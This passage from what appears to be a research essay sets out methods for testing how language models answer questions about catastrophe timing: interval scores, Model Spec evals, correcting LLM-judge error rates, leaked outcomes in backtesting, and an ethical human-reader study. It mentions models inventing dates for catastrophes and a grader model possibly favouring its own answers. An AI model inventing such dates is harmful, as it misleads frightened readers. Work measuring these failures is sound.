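If coverage were the only measure, a model could score well by answering "between tomorrow and the year 3000". Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used the interval score, a proper scoring rule that equals the width of the range plus a penalty if the event falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the event to the nearest end of the range. A 30-day range that ends ten days before the event scores 30 + 20 × 10 = 230, while a 60-day range that contains the event scores 60. A ten-year range that contains the event scores about 3,650.

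To test wording, testers can ask a model for an answer in words, then ask for the same chance as a number. They can compare the two using *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 115 phrases with the average number people attach to each. The paper also has a separate list for each model, based on how often the model's answers were right when it used a phrase. For catastrophe answers, the human list is the better standard because it shows what a reader is likely to understand. But it gives only averages, and readers differ widely, so testers should also ask some people what chance they took from the answer.

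### Model Spec evaluations and grading errors

OpenAI already tests how well its models follow its published rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. Each conversation comes with a short note on what would count as following the rule. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is at least 6.

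The pass rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the test, so its top score may partly reflect a bias toward its own style of answer. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are simple and the scores are not weighted by importance. The evaluation also has fewer than three conversations per point, which is too few to show much about any single rule, such as how to express uncertainty.

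The format would still suit a test about catastrophes. Researchers checked each grading note by writing sample replies, having people label them as following or breaking the rule, and comparing the grader's verdicts with those labels. Catastrophe questions need such notes because a good answer can contain a date. The grader should pass "The pastor named 12 October, and there is no reason to believe it." It should also pass an answer that gives a year and clearly defines it as the year by which the chance of the catastrophe reaches 50%.

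Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose a model invents a date in 1% of its answers, and the grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the good answers. It will flag 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 6% of all answers, so the model will look six times as unreliable as it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that works for failures as follows:

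true rate = (*f* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *f* is the share of answers flagged, *a* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *b* is the share of good answers that it passes. In the example, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.01, the true rate. Testers have to estimate *a* and *b* from answers that people have also graded. When failures are rare, a small error in *b* can shift the result by more than the true rate.

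The graders in AbstentionBench and SPINE matched human judgments on about 88% of the answers checked. That is too low for measuring a failure rate near 1%, so people should read every answer the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. If the grader catches only half of the invented dates, finding none in 300 answers puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

### Leaked outcomes

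Testing models on past events gives faster results, but it carries the same risk of leaked outcomes as training on them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes searches for evidence on about 390 resolved questions, using filters meant to exclude later pages. The searches still returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

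On 93 questions where the search returned pages that gave strong clues or the answer itself, a model's Brier score was 0.24 when it read only pages without such leaks, barely better than always answering 50%. Its score improved to about 0.11 when it read the pages with leaks. Some leaks were subtle. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

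Blocking web search isn't enough either, because the model may have learned about the event in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes models that have memorized the outcome from those that have only absorbed later evidence related to it. A model trained after February 2026 may have learned when the strike on Iran began, so The Jerusalem Post's question no longer tests whether it will invent a date. Questions about crises need to be replaced regularly or have their names and dates disguised, as in SocietyBench.

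The choice of past questions can also reveal outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which testers could have confirmed every possible answer. Questions about human extinction don't meet this requirement. The safest method is to ask about events that have not happened yet, store the answers and wait, which should take months rather than decades for the stand-in events.

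### A study with human readers

Automatic tests cannot show whether an answer helps a frightened person. Researchers could study this by randomly assigning people to read a bare refusal, a probability with one practical step, or the same probability in a shorter and warmer answer. They could then ask readers what probability they took from the answer, whether a precaution at a given price was worth buying, and how anxious they felt. Ratings of how much readers liked the answer would not be enough, since Kim and colleagues' results suggest that people may prefer an answer that misleads them.

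Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in anxiety between two kinds of answer. They should measure anxiety before the answer, right after it and a few days later, since reassurance can wear off. Some participants should be able to ask again as often as they like, so researchers can see whether an answer leads to repeated checking.

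The study has to include anxious people, because results from calm volunteers may not apply to them, but they also face the greatest risk of harm. An ethics board should approve the study. Participants should know the subject before they agree, and be able to leave at any time without losing their payment. Researchers should begin with people who report little anxiety, and include people who report more only if the first results show no lasting distress. They should exclude anyone in a current mental health crisis and help that person get support.

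Researchers should not show anxious participants an invented date for a real catastrophe, even if they explain afterward that it was invented, because participants may keep thinking about it. They can test the effect of an exact date on calmer volunteers, using a catastrophe in a clearly fictional country. A clinician should be available throughout, and an independent monitor should be able to withdraw any version of the answer that raises anxiety beyond a limit set in advance.
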